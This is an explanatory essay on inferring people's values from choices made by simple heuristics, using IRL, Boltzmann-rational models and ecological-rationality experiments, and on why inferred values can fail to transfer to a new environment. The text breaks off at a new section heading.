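# Inferring human values from heuristic choices and acting on them in a different environment

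## What does it mean to infer values from choices made by simple rules?

Inferring values means working out what a person wants from what the person does. Economists do it to predict what people will buy or how they will travel. AI researchers do it so that a machine can act on someone's behalf without a complete list of that person's wishes, which nobody knows how to write. Both groups usually start by assuming that people choose what they value most, with some random error.

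People often choose by a simple rule. A shopper compares two phones on price and ignores the rest, or a tenant takes whichever flat is closer to work. Psychologists call such a rule a heuristic, a way of choosing that saves effort by leaving out some of the available information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts that Herbert Simon, who introduced the term "bounded rationality", wanted a theory of choice that fits the information and computing power organisms actually have in the environments where they live. A rule that works well in a person's usual environment is called "ecologically rational", but it can work badly in a different one. A system that infers values from choices made in the usual environment may mistake the rule for the value, and the mistake won't show until the system acts for the person somewhere else.

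### The parts of the problem

A value function, which machine-learning researchers call a reward function, assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the person wants more. A planner is whatever turns those values into choices, including any heuristics, biases and limits of attention. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat the planner as a mathematical function that takes a value function and returns a policy, which specifies what the person does in every situation. The environment consists of the options a person faces, how often each one occurs, and how actions lead to outcomes.

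An observer sees the choices and usually knows something about the environment, but can't see the value function or the planner. To explain the behaviour completely, the observer has to guess both together, as a planner-value pair. Armstrong and Mindermann call a pair compatible with a policy if its planner, given its value function, produces that policy.

An example from Steinhardt and Evans shows why the planner matters. Someone walks from home to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes that people know everything relevant will infer that this person wanted a walk. An observer who allows that the person may not have known the opening hours will naturally infer that they wanted a drink. Both explanations fit the behavior, but a helpful machine would suggest a longer route if it accepted the first and an open café if it accepted the second.

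That machine acts in a second environment, which may differ from the one where the observer collected the choices. Using the inferred values there is called transfer. Regret measures how badly transfer goes, and it equals the true value of the best thing the machine could have done minus the true value of what it did. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, score an inferred value function by its largest regret across a set of environments.

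### Revealed preference and inverse reinforcement learning

Economists infer values from choices through revealed preference. Under the definition in *Revealed Preference and Order Representation* (Da Silva and Bonini, 2026), a consumer who buys one bundle of goods when another was also affordable reveals a preference for the first. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed going further and defining preference by choice, with no reference to mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, the proposal was influential but economists largely did not follow it, and the prevailing view now seems to be that a preference is a ranking in someone's head. If preference simply is choice, a tenant cannot choose against their own preferences, and no heuristic can get those preferences wrong. The problem of inferring values from heuristic choices therefore exists only if values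 are distinct from the choices.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the machine-learning version of inferring values from choices. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and the computer searches for behaviour that scores well on it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed IRL as the reverse task of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. A common form uses Bayes' rule. The observer starts with a probability for each candidate value function, multiplies it by the probability that a person with those values would have made the observed choice, and rescales the results to sum to one. This requires a planner, to predict what a person with given values would do, and a list of what else the person could have done. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, warn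 that observers often have to guess this list, and that a wrong guess can lead them to infer the wrong values.

### The Boltzmann-rational model

Ng and Russell's optimal chooser never slips. Real people do, so most later work assumes a noisy planner:

P(a) ∝ exp(β · value of a)

The probability of choosing an option is the exponential of β times its value, divided by the sum of the same expression over all the options. The number β, which cannot be negative, represents how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose the person is choosing between two flats, one worth 4 and the other worth 3. At β = 0 they are equally likely to pick either. They pick the better flat 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3, and this approaches 100% as β grows without limit. With two options, only the difference in value matters for a given β. If the difference is 2 instead of 1, the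 person picks the better flat 88% of the time at β = 1, so in this model large mistakes are rarer than small ones.

β and the values come tangled together. Double every value, halve β, and all the probabilities stay the same, which is why nobody can estimate β without some known reward to calibrate against, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out. In practice researchers mostly pick a constant. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, describe this as the normal treatment in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method by which developers train chatbots on people's judgements of which answer is better. A bad guess has a cost, and it is worse to guess too high: *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found overestimates of β particularly harmful.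 That makes sense, because an observer who thinks someone careful will take each slip for a considered judgement.

Jeon and colleagues make a respectable case for the formula by deriving it as the least committal assumption (technically, the maximum-entropy distribution) about a person who on average gets within some fixed distance of the best option. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that the formula allows only for random errors, while people depart from the optimum in systematic ways. Whatever β is, a person who fits the formula picks the better of two options at least half the time. Someone who always takes the flat worth 3 over the flat worth 4 therefore doesn't fit at any β, and an observer who insists on the model can accommodate this person only by changing the values assigned to the flats.

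### Why infer values at all?

The argument for inferring people's values rather than copying their behavior goes back to Ng and Russell, who called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). A commuter who turns left at the bakery to get home can't use that habit in another town, but will still want to get home. Ho and Griffiths (2021) make the same point about predicting people in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*. If you know what a rational agent values, you can derive its choices in any new setting. A catalogue of heuristics doesn't let you do this, because it is hard to know which heuristic people will use in a setting nobody has studied.

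Sometimes this works well. In the early 1970s, before the BART rail system opened, the economist Daniel McFadden surveyed Bay Area travellers and used a choice model with the same exponential formula to forecast how many would ride it. By McFadden's own account in Access Magazine, the official forecast for BART's share of work trips was about 15%, McFadden's team forecast 6.3%, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden adds that the team was to some extent right for the wrong reasons. The model overestimated both people's willingness to walk to a station and how many would still take the bus, and these errors presumably pushed the BART forecast in opposite directions.

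Simulated robots provide a cleaner case. In *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), researchers learned a reward function from a four-legged robot running forward, then disabled its two front legs and trained a new controller on the learned reward. The new controller came close to expert scores in all five trials. Copying the old gait would presumably have been little use with the front legs disabled. The demonstrator was an expert policy, close to optimal at its task, so the experiment is good evidence that values inferred from a chooser who pursues them well can still guide action in a changed environment. It doesn't show what happens when the chooser follows a shortcut.

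### A tenant and eight flats

Suppose a tenant is choosing between flats that have three yes/no attributes: near work, quiet and bright. The tenant's true values are 3 for near, 2 for quiet and 2 for bright, and a flat is worth the sum of what it has. But the tenant uses a shortcut instead of adding, comparing two flats on nearness first, on quiet only if they tie on nearness, and on brightness only if they also tie on quiet. This is called a lexicographic rule because dictionaries order words the same way. Under this rule, the tenant always chooses a near flat over a distant one, even if only the distant one is quiet and bright.

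There are eight possible flats:

| Flat | True value (3, 2, 2) | Tenant's ranking | Value under 4, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| near, quiet, bright | 7 | 1st | 7 |
| near, quiet | 5 | 2nd | 6 |
| near, bright | 5 | 3rd | 5 |
| near only | 3 | 4th | 4 |
| quiet, bright | 4 | 5th | 3 |
| quiet only | 2 | 6th | 2 |
| bright only | 2 | 7th | 1 |
| none | 0 | 8th | 0 |

Eight flats make 28 pairs. In 25 of them, the tenant following the rule picks the flat with the higher true value. In two more (near-and-quiet against near-and-bright, and quiet-only against bright-only), the flats are worth the same. In the last pair, the tenant picks the near-only flat, worth 3, over the quiet-and-bright flat, worth 4.

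Now suppose the old city's market never offers that pair, perhaps because different agencies let the two kinds of flat in different seasons. The rule then serves the tenant as well as careful addition would, with much less effort, and nobody could call the tenant irrational for using it.

An observer who assumes that the tenant adds up values can learn from the other 27 pairs only that nearness counts for more than quiet, that quiet counts for at least as much as brightness, and that brightness counts for something. Weights of 4 for nearness, 2 for quiet and 1 for brightness meet those conditions, and so do the true weights of 3, 2 and 2. The market never offers the one pair that could distinguish between them by showing whether nearness outweighs quiet and brightness together.

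An observer with the Boltzmann-rational model does slightly worse than that. When two flats are worth the same, the model predicts that the tenant will choose either one with equal probability. The tenant's rule always picks the quieter one, which the observer mistakes for a difference in value. If each of the 27 pairs comes up once and β is 1, the tenant's choices are about 2.8 times as probable under values of 4, 2, 1 as under the true values, and this ratio grows with more choices of the same kind.

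Then the tenant moves to a city where the choice is often between a near-only flat and a quiet-and-bright one, and lets the system choose. Using the weights 4, 2 and 1, the system scores the near-only flat at 4 and the quiet-and-bright flat at 3, so it picks the near-only flat. By the tenant's true values, the near-only flat is worth 3 and the other is worth 4, so the regret is one unit each time. If the pair turns up in 30 searches out of 100, the tenant loses 30 units. A system that copied the tenant's rule would have lost the same amount, so inferring values brought no benefit.

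The error is also hard to detect. Adding up 4, 2 and 1 reproduces the tenant's whole ranking, including the pair that the rule gets wrong, so anyone who audits the system by checking its predictions of the tenant's choices, in either city, will find no mistakes. "Adds, with values 4, 2, 1" and "goes attribute by attribute, with values 3, 2, 2" are two planner-value pairs that produce identical behaviour, a small instance of an ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann prove is general. This also makes the BART forecast somewhat less impressive, because a correct prediction of what people will do is weak evidence about what they want if they use the same rules in the new environment.

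### What changes between one environment and the next

In the tenant's case, only the options changed, and a pair that used to be absent became common. Flats had the same attributes in both cities, and those attributes affected the tenant's life in the same way.

The consequences of actions can change as well, and this can spoil the transfer even when the person is perfectly rational. Suppose the tenant gives 3 points to nearness because it means a short commute. In a city with a fast tram, a flat across town may give the same commute, so a system that still gives 3 points to nearness would be favouring nearer flats for no benefit. A similar problem arises in IRL, where many different reward functions lead to the same behaviour in one environment, and some of them contain bonuses for intermediate steps that were useful only because of how that environment worked. *Learning Robust Rewards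 with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes how such a reward may no longer produce optimal behaviour once the dynamics (the way actions lead to outcomes) change.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that none of the standard models of the chooser can guarantee transfer to arbitrary new dynamics, even when the model is the right one. For small changes in dynamics, *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives conditions under which a reward learned from a single expert still transfers. The 2022 paper also shows that transfer is trivially safe when only the starting situation differs. This guarantee doesn't cover the tenant, even though only the mix of flats on offer has changed, because it assumes a value function that gives the right answer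 in every situation the old environment could contain, and 4, 2, 1 gives the wrong answer in one that the market happened never to produce.

Finally, the person's own rule may change. Horter and colleagues note that people lean on biases more under some conditions, such as time pressure, and a tenant with a free month might well start weighing everything. This does no harm to a system that already has the right values and has stopped learning, but it can mislead one that keeps learning from the tenant's choices while assuming the old rule. Suppose an observer has correctly worked out that the tenant uses a lexicographic rule, comparing flats one attribute at a time, starting with nearness. In the new city the tenant takes the time to weigh all the attributes together and chooses a quiet, bright flat over a nearer one. The observer, still assuming a lexicographic rule, has to conclude that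 nearness no longer comes first for this tenant, even though it is still worth 3, more than either of the other attributes.

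## When does a simple rule of choice serve a person's values well?

The tenant's shortcut did no harm in the old city because of what the market there offered. Herbert Simon pointed out in 1956 that people's environments often have features that let them choose simply without losing much, as Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues recount in *Studies in Ecological Rationality* (2022). One of Simon's simple methods was satisficing, which means setting a standard and taking the first option that meets it. Someone who takes the first flat under a certain rent does well if decent cheap flats come up often and the best of them is only slightly better than the rest.

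In the 1990s a group around the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer turned this idea into a research programme. They wrote heuristics down precisely enough to run as computer programs, then tested where each one succeeds. In *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) treat a heuristic as ecologically rational to the degree that it fits the structure of an environment. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) gives the example of a baseball fielder who catches a high ball by watching it and adjusting running speed to keep the angle of gaze constant. The fielder needn't estimate wind, spin or distance, but the heuristic works only if the ball is already high in the air.

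### Take-the-best and tallying

The group's best-known heuristic, take-the-best, is a way of judging which of two things scores higher on some measure, using yes/no clues that psychologists call cues. It has three parts:

1. Search: look at the cues one at a time, starting with the most valid.
2. Stopping: stop at the first cue that favours one option over the other.
3. Decision: pick the option that this cue favours, and ignore the remaining cues.

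The validity of a cue is R / (R + W), where R is the number of pairs in which the cue alone gives the right answer and W is the number in which it gives the wrong one. Pairs that the cue doesn't distinguish don't count.

Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues (2008), in *One-Reason Decision Making*, compare pairs of American cities to judge which has more homelessness per head. The most valid of their six cues is rent control, at 0.90. Neither Chicago nor New Orleans has rent control, so someone using take-the-best moves on to the next cue, a low vacancy rate. Only Chicago has one, so they choose Chicago, which is correct. Between Chicago and New York, rent control points to New York, which is wrong.

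Tallying is even simpler in one way, because it doesn't require ranking the cues. You count the cues in favour of each option and pick the option with more. Chicago has four of the six cues and New York has five, so tallying gets that pair wrong too. The chapter's four example cities, which also include Los Angeles, form six pairs, and each rule gets five of them right.

### When a shortcut matches addition

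The usual standard of comparison is weighted addition, which multiplies each attribute by a weight for its importance and sums the results. A lexicographic rule, such as take-the-best or the tenant's rule, chooses the same option from every pair if the attributes are yes/no and the weights are noncompensatory, meaning that each is larger than the sum of all later ones, as with 8, 4, 2 and 1. Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage proved this. The choices match because an option that is ahead on the first attribute that differs stays ahead even if the other option wins on every later attribute.

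The rule can also agree with addition when the weights are less steep, for some pairs of options. If one flat is at least as good as another on every attribute and better on at least one, it dominates, and any sensible rule will pick it. A weaker condition, cumulative dominance, requires only that one option stays level or ahead as you add up the attributes in order of importance. Şimşek (2013), in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, illustrates it with coins. Anyone who knows the order of the coins' values, even without the exact amounts, can tell that six dollar coins, four fifty-cent coins and two ten-cent coins are worth more than three, five and one of the same, because the running totals are 6 against 3, 10 against 8 and 12 against 9. Only one of the tenant's 28 pairs of flats fails this test, and it is the only pair the tenant's rule gets wrong.

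These conditions let a shortcut match addition with the right weights, but it can never beat it. To do better, the shortcut has to compete with someone who doesn't know the right weights and must estimate them from limited data. Statisticians split the expected squared error of such an estimate into three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far off the estimates are on average, variance is how much they jump around from one sample to the next, and noise is what no method can remove. Leaving noise aside, a method with a bias of 2 and a variance of 1 has an error of 5, while a method with no bias and a variance of 9 has an error of 9. Take-the-best needs only an order of cues, so it has little to get wrong in a small sample. Multiple regression, the standard statistical method for estimating weights, has to put a number on every cue and allow for the correlations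 between them. (The neat sum holds for squared errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that bias and variance combine differently when an answer is simply right or wrong, as it is in these comparisons, so the formula is a guide to what happens more than a derivation of it.)

The number of cues also matters. With only a few cues for many objects, minor cues can rarely outweigh a misleading major one, and Gigerenzer and colleagues report that take-the-best beats tallying in most small environments of this kind. Extra cues help tallying more than take-the-best, because some cues can offset errors in others.

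### Tests on real data

Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested the rules in 1999 on 20 sets of real data, including house prices, professors' salaries, ozone levels and school drop-out rates. The sets had between 11 and 395 objects and between 3 and 19 cues. The researchers let each method learn from one part of a data set (fitting) and then had it judge pairs from the part it hadn't seen (prediction). Todd and Gigerenzer give the averages:

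| Method | Cues looked up | Correct in fitting | Correct in prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist (cues in random order) | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression was the most accurate on the data it had learned from, but its accuracy fell nine points on new cases, while take-the-best's fell four. We would expect this if regression was fitting chance patterns in the sample.

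The lead is small and depends on the set-up. When the researchers replaced the yes/no cues with exact numbers, take-the-best and regression tied at 76%, according to Hogarth and Karelaia (2004), in *Ignoring information in binary choice with continuous variables*. *Decision Heuristics for Comparison* (2017) tested simple heuristics against stronger methods, including random forests and support vector machines, on 56 data sets. The heuristics were on average a few percentage points behind the best method, though in many of the data sets they came first for some training sample sizes.

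Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, have a more basic objection to the idea that ignoring information helps. They prove that Bayesian inference produces tallying and take-the-best when it starts with an infinitely strong assumption about the cues' weights, so that no data can change them. They then tested models with weaker versions of tallying's assumption on the same 20 data sets. An intermediate model, which let the data change the weights a little, beat tallying on all 20. They also found that take-the-best predicted house prices better than regression with 20 training cases, but worse with 100. The heuristics seem to work because they contain a good guess about the environment, which helps most when someone has little data, but that guess can be wrong in a different environment.

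Todd and Gigerenzer argue that important cues tend to stay important, so a simple rule should survive a moderate change in the environment better than a finely tuned one. That would help people who move, but the 20 tests can't show it, because the new cases came from the same data sets as the old ones. The tests measured how well a rule handles unfamiliar cities or houses in a familiar environment.

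### How success hides the rule

Şimşek measured how often real data meet the conditions for a shortcut to give the same decision as a rule that adds up weighted attributes. The study covered 51 data sets from fields including medicine, sport and transport, each with between 12 and 601 objects. For each data set, Şimşek fitted an additive rule by regression and checked how often the highest-weighted attribute on which two objects differed would alone have given the same decision.

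Noncompensatory weights were rare. In the yes/no versions of the data, only 17% of the fitted rules had them on average, and in 32 of the 51 data sets almost none did. Even so, choosing by the first attribute that differed gave the same decision as the full sum in 93% of pairs on average, and in 96% in the median data set. With the original numbers instead of yes/no values, the average was 83%. Şimşek took the order of attributes from the additive rule, so these figures show how often the shortcut can match the full sum. People who order their attributes badly will match it less often.

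This agreement makes it harder to infer a person's values from their choices. In the median yes/no data set, someone using the shortcut makes the same choice that careful addition would in 96 cases out of 100. An observer using the Boltzmann-rational model can mistake the other four for random slips, but they all come from pairs in which the lesser attributes together outweigh the greater one.

Many of the choices also carry very little information. On average, in 51% of Şimşek's yes/no pairs, one object dominated the other or the two were equally good. When one option dominates, adding with any positive weights, tallying and take-the-best all lead to the same choice, so an observer can't tell which rule the person is using. Cumulative dominance, which includes those pairs, covered 87%, and a choice from such a pair can at most show which attributes matter more. Only the other 13% can show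 how much more. Choices in a real market may be somewhat more informative, because landlords usually have to charge less for a worse flat, so tenants must trade price against quality.

More data of the same kind won't necessarily help, as the tenant's case showed with three attributes. Martignon and Hoffrage's theorem extends this to any number of attributes, and the error can grow as the number increases. Someone who checks six yes/no attributes in a fixed order, and chooses by the first one on which the options differ, makes exactly the same choices as someone who adds up the attributes with weights of 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. This is true even if the first person cares about all six almost equally.

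In a passage that Gigerenzer and Brighton quote, Richard Dawkins wrote that a fielder catching a ball "behaves as if he had solved a set of differential equations". Dawkins was careful to say "as if". An observer who took the description literally would expect the fielder to be able to point to the landing spot in advance, but the gaze trick doesn't require that ability.

### Choices without a right answer

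Most of this evidence concerns judgments that somebody can check. For example, you can look up which city has more homelessness and calculate a cue's validity from its hits and misses. But a tenant choosing between two flats usually learns what only one of them is like to live in, and has no record to show which would have been better.

In a simulation, researchers can test how well a simple rule serves a set of values because they specify the values themselves. Fasolo, McClelland and Todd did this with 21 options and six attributes. Hogarth and Karelaia report that when the attributes had unequal weights, using just one captured at least 90% of the total value. When the weights were equal and options that were better on one attribute tended to be worse on others, each extra attribute helped. So simple rules can serve values well, at least for values the researchers chose, but an observer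 of a real person is still trying to find out what that person's values are.

The argument from scarce data doesn't easily apply to a person's own values either. Someone who already knows how much quiet matters to them doesn't have to estimate its weight, so a shortcut can save them effort but can't lead to a better choice than weighing and adding up everything they care about. A shortcut might help someone who has never lived on a noisy street and is guessing how it would feel.

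Going attribute by attribute may also reflect what a person values, rather than being a shortcut. Todd and Gigerenzer note that people treat some things, such as love or military honour, as impossible to trade for anything else. If a tenant feels that way about living near a sick parent, no amount of quiet or light could make up for living farther away, and the lexicographic rule expresses what the tenant wants. The tenant's choices would look the same as those of someone using the rule to save effort.

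### The dispute over biases

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose experiments in the 1970s founded the heuristics-and-biases school, viewed heuristics less favorably. Kahneman described their aim as mapping the systematic biases that separate people's beliefs and choices from the optimal ones (quoted in Ortmann and Spiliopoulos, *Ecological rationality and economics*, 2023).

The school's case is strongest where there is no outside answer to check a choice against, because consistency is then one of the few tests left. Its framing experiments show that people choose differently when the same outcomes are described in different words. If a person switches options when only the description changes, at least one of the choices fails to serve their values, unless the options are equally good. Todd and Gigerenzer reply that heuristics are for getting good results in the real world, not for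 being coherent. This reply is strong for judgments of city size, where anyone can measure the results, but much weaker for values.

Tversky also wrote that elimination by aspects, a rule that considers desired features one at a time and discards the options that lack each one, "cannot be defended as a rational procedure of choice". Gigerenzer and Brighton answer such dismissals with the results from the 20 data sets. But those results don't settle the disagreement, because the tests measured how well rules predict facts and Tversky was writing about choosing what one prefers.

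Ortmann and Spiliopoulos, who side with the ecological school, make a better argument for it. Experimenters tend to pick tasks on which competing theories disagree sharply, and such tasks may be rare outside the laboratory. Similarly, optical illusions rarely fool anyone in the street, and the features of the visual system that produce them may be the best available for ordinary scenes. Ortmann and Spiliopoulos want researchers to judge people's rationality over a wide range of situations, including those people actually meet. This is a fair defence of the people, but it is less reassuring about a system that acts for them elsewhere, because choices that are rare in their usual environment may be common in the new one.

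### Counting the cost of thinking

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths take a position between the two schools, which they call resource-rational analysis. They keep the idea of an optimum but include the cost of reaching it, so that the best heuristic is the one that maximises

expected value of the resulting choices − cost of the time and effort spent

Suppose a shortcut saves a person effort worth 0.5 units per choice compared with adding everything up, but leads to an option 1 unit worse in 30 choices out of 100. The shortcut then loses 0.3 units per choice on average and saves 0.5, so the person is right to use it despite the mistakes. A bias can therefore be real and still be worth having. This also partly answers Ho and Griffiths's complaint that a catalogue of heuristics doesn't predict which one people will use in a new setting, because the formula at least gives a prediction.

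Todd and Gigerenzer reject this approach, which they call optimization under constraints, arguing that working out the best moment to stop thinking can take more knowledge and computation than ignoring the limits altogether. A defender can answer that the formula is a standard researchers use to judge choices, and that evolution or practice may bring people close to it without anyone calculating it. A harder problem for inference is that nobody directly observes how much weight a person gives to saving effort. If an observer may set that weight as high as they like, almost any careless choice will look optimal.

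A computer can also add up six attributes with almost no effort, so there is no reason for it to use a shortcut that made sense only because adding is tiring. For the person in the example, whether the shortcut is worth using depends on the environment. If its bad choices rose from 30 in 100 to more than 50, the losses would outweigh the effort saved, and a resource-rational person would start adding.

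## Do people change their rules when the environment changes?

To test whether people switch rules as readily as a resource-rational person would, psychologists have let them learn in one environment and then changed it. In most of these experiments, the participants are trying to earn money. Because the researchers know this goal, they can tell a bad rule from an unusual preference, which an observer outside the laboratory can't do.

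### Learning which rule pays

In 2006 Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto gave people 168 choices between two investments, with feedback after each one. Take-the-best (going by the most valid cue that separates the options) earned more for one group, while weighted addition earned more for the other. Each group gradually moved towards the rule that earned it more.

Rieskamp (2008), in *The importance of learning when making inferences*, sets out the theory behind this experiment. Each rule has a score, and the chance that a person uses a rule is its share of the total:

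P(rule) = score of that rule / sum of all scores

The payoff from each choice is added to the score of the rule that produced it. Suppose addition starts at 15 and take-the-best at 3, and each success adds 1. At first the person uses take-the-best one time in six, and take-the-best needs at least 12 successes to equal addition's score.

The starting scores matter because people bring rules with them to a new environment. Newell, Weston and Shanks had 24 people choose between two companies' shares 180 times, charging a penny for each of six cues and paying 7 pence for a correct answer. Someone who bought every cue made at most a penny per choice, while someone who guessed without buying any made 3.5 pence on average. Even so, Rieskamp estimates that participants leaned towards addition at the start, by 59 to 41. By the last third of the experiment, 11 of the 24 seemed to be using take-the-best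 and nine were still weighing several cues. An observer would therefore have fitted a different planner to the early choices than to the late ones.

People who are new to a task tend to find a suitable rule. Bröder and Newell (2008), in *Challenging some common beliefs*, compare 11 experimental conditions in which the task was new and find a correlation of 0.83 between the payoff of take-the-best relative to addition and how many people used it. *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* reports that people also adapt their rules across a wide range of gambles, in an experiment about ten times larger than earlier ones of its type.

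But in all 11 conditions, a sizeable share of people used the worse rule. Bröder and Newell looked for a personality trait that would predict which rule a person uses, but none of 15 plausible candidates did. So an observer who knows the environment can make a fair guess about which rule most people will use, but not about which one a particular tenant will use.

### When the payoffs change

Arndt Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer tested whether people who have settled on a rule change it when the environment changes. Each of their 120 participants chose among three companies' shares 160 times, using four cues, and each piece of information they looked up cost 4% of the gain. For half of the participants, the market changed after 80 choices, and the rule that had earned more now earned less. Half of that group got a hint about the change.

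Rieskamp later reanalysed the data, classifying each person as a user of either take-the-best or addition. These are the results for the last 80 choices:

| Better rule in first half | Better rule in second half | Used take-the-best in second half | Used addition in second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | Take-the-best | 77% | 23% |
| Take-the-best | Addition | 73% | 27% |
| Addition | Addition | 30% | 70% |
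| Addition | Take-the-best | 65% | 35% |

The change made almost no difference to people who started where take-the-best worked well. In a market where it worked poorly, 73% of them used it, compared with 77% where it still worked well. People who started with addition seem to have adapted much better.

Bröder and Schiffer had classified the same choices differently, allowing for three more rules that weigh several cues. Under their classification, the people who started with addition did not switch to take-the-best. Bröder and Newell conclude that rules that add up cues were somewhat more likely to become bad habits. In both analyses, many people kept their original rule after the environment changed, but the analyses differ on which people did.

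A later experiment supports Bröder and Schiffer on this point. In *The environment matters*, Kämmer, Gaissmaier and Czienskowski (2013) asked 40 individuals and 40 pairs to choose between two oil-drilling sites, 156 times in each of two environments. In each environment, the better rule was right 88% of the time and the other rule 62%. When take-the-best was the better rule in the first environment, 15 of 20 individuals used it. When it became the better rule only in the second, none of the other 20 did. Addition was easier to pick up late, and 13 of 20 individuals used it when it was the better rule in the second environment.

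The price of information may explain why the direction differs from Rieskamp's table. Information was free in the drilling task, which makes it natural to keep weighing everything. It was expensive in the share task, and Rieskamp suggests that this made people lean towards take-the-best at first.

Individuals who moved to the environment that favoured take-the-best probably shifted part of the way from addition to take-the-best. They got 69% of choices right, down from 85% in the first environment but above the 62% that strict addition would have earned.

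However, there is some reason to doubt labels such as "take-the-best user". In an earlier experiment with the same task and no change of environment, Kämmer and colleagues classified 13 of 20 individuals as using take-the-best when they compared it with addition, tallying and guessing. When they added more rules to the comparison, the number fell to six, even though the choices were the same. What people looked up didn't help distinguish addition from take-the-best either, because those whose rule suited their environment opened about 81% of the boxes whichever of the two they were classified as using.

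This is a problem for an observer who hopes that a new environment will correct old mistakes. The tenant's new city offers a choice the old one didn't, between a flat that is only near and one that is quiet and bright but not near. If the tenant still compares flats one attribute at a time, the tenant will take the near one. An observer who assumes the tenant adds up the value of every attribute will treat this as direct proof that the tenant values nearness more than quiet and brightness combined. The observer believed this on thin evidence before the move and now believes it firmly, even though it is false.

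If the tenant does switch to addition, the observer who goes wrong is the one who had correctly identified the old rule.

### Why an old rule lingers

In Rieskamp's theory, people keep a bad rule for two reasons. Someone who nearly always uses take-the-best rarely tries anything else, so they rarely find out that addition now pays better. Take-the-best has also built up a large score from past successes, so addition needs many successes to overtake it. When Rieskamp ran the model past the end of Bröder and Schiffer's experiment, the model needed about 100 more choices, on top of the 80 people had already made in the new market, before it became more likely to use addition than take-the-best.

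Real people changed faster than that. Rieskamp therefore tried a version in which old payoffs fade by about 7% with each choice, so a payoff loses half its influence after ten choices. It followed the slow drift in people's choices more closely, but for 90 of the 120 participants the improvement was too small to justify the extra parameter.

Bröder and Schiffer thought instead that people work out a good rule when a task is new, then follow it as a routine without checking whether it still works. Rieskamp objects that people in the unchanged markets kept improving throughout the experiment, which suggests they were still checking.

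The dispute affects how to interpret the choices someone makes soon after moving to another city. Those choices should reflect a new rule if people rethink their rules whenever they notice that a task is new, but mostly the old rule if people learn only from results. The evidence favours slow learning, at least when the new task resembles the old, as choosing a flat in a new city resembles choosing one in the old city. Bröder and Newell report that a hint about the change did little to help people adapt, as did moving them to a similar but different task. Kämmer and colleagues told everyone that the drilling would move from one country to another, but no individual took up take-the-best.

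Alternatively, people may have only one rule and adjust it. In an evidence-accumulation model, a person collects information until the case for one option passes a threshold. With a low threshold they stop after the first cue that separates the options, as take-the-best does, and with a high one they weigh nearly everything. Bröder and Newell say that the data can't yet distinguish a change of rule from a change of threshold. The difference matters to an observer because a threshold can move a little at a time. Someone halfway between the two rules would fit neither planner well, and their choices could easily look like noise.

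### Guessing the odds from the size of the prize

Some rules concern what people believe about their options. Big prizes are usually hard to win, so a person who doesn't know the odds can guess them from the prize. Timothy Pleskac and Ralph Hertwig proposed in 2014 that people do this, and called it the risk-reward heuristic. For a bet that costs l to play and offers winnings of g, the guess is:

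probability of winning = l / (l + g)

If a bet costs 2 and offers 98 plus the return of the stake, the guessed chance of winning is 2 in 100, which would make the bet fair.

Hertwig and colleagues explain why competition tends to make larger rewards less likely. Suppose two places each have ten prizes, worth 100 apiece in one and 50 in the other. People move to the richer place until it has twice as many competitors, say 40 against 20. Each person's chance of winning a prize is then 25% in the richer place and 50% in the other, so a prize twice as large is half as likely.

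In *Exploiting risk–reward structures in decision making under uncertainty* (2018), Leuker, Pachur and colleagues tested whether people pick up a link between prize size and odds without being taught it. Their three studies had 352 participants in total. In one experiment, people first named selling prices for gambles whose odds they could see. Large prizes came with low odds for one group and high odds for another, while for a third group the two were unrelated. Nobody told the participants to look for a pattern or gave them feedback. The participants then chose between a sure amount and a gamble with hidden odds. When the prize was large, people who had seen large prizes paired with high odds took the gamble about three times in five, compared with about one time in five for those who had seen them paired with low odds.

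The groups all faced the same kind of choice and presumably had similar tastes for risk, but their experience differed. Suppose someone used to big prizes being rare takes a sure 100 over a gamble that pays 1,000 with hidden odds. They put the chance of winning at 5%, which makes the gamble worth 50 on average, so refusing it is sensible. An observer who assumes even odds values the gamble at 500 and concludes that they hate risk. A system built on that conclusion would keep refusing good gambles for them in places where big prizes are common.

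Hertwig and colleagues note that the link shouldn't hold in a newly forming market, where competitors haven't yet spread out across the options, or where there is enough of something for everyone. People seem to be partly aware of this. In experiments published by Pleskac and colleagues in 2021, people's guesses about the odds of getting things such as rental flats changed with the conditions and with their experience. That makes the heuristic less rigid than the routines in the share market. It also means that a tenant may never apply for a bright, cheap flat because they assume they won't get it, and an observer who sees no application may decide that the tenant doesn't care about light.

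### Values learned by comparison

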